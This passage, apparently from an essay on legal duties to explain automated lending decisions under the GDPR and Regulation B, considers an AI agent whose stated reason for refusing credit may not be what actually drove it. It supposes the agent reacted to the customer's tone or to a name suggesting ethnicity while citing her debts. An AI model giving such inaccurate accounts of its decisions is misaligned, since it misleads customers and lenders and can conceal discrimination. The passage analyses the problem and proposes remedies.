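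This view has practical advantages. Human decision-makers can't always identify the causes of their own judgements either, as Clancey found with physicians. Most customers couldn't understand a detailed causal account of a language model, and the CJEU has ruled out explanations that amount to a complex formula. If a human reviewer looks at the whole application afresh, the customer may get a fair decision without anyone discovering what influenced the agent.

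The opposing view is that an inaccurate reason defeats the purpose of the duty. The CJEU ties the GDPR right to a person's ability to contest a decision, and the customer can't contest the agent's reaction to her message if she doesn't know about it. She might spend a year paying off debt, apply again in the same tone and be refused again. The ICO also wants the reasons to help people change their behaviour and get a better result, which works only if the reasons are accurate.

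The risk is greater if the hidden factor is unlawful. Suppose the agent reacted to the customer's name, which suggested her ethnicity, rather than to her tone. A justification based on her debts would look just as convincing and would help conceal the discrimination.

The second view is stronger for discretionary decisions, at least under the GDPR and Regulation B, because both require an account of what the organisation actually did. A lender needs to know whether the reason it gives made a difference to the decision, which it can test with reruns, but it doesn't have to explain every activation in the model. It is unclear how much evidence of this kind a court would demand, and whether a lender must look for influences it has no reason to suspect.

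If the shop's tests show that tone caused the refusal, the shop should cancel the decision rather than send a more candid letter, and have a person reconsider the application without seeing the agent's recommendation.

For future applications, the shop could let fixed rules make the decision and use the agent only to collect documents and put the result into plain language. The reasons would then come from the rules that produced the result, as they did in MYCIN. The shop would still have to check that the agent had copied the customer's income and debts correctly, but it would need only a good trace to do so.
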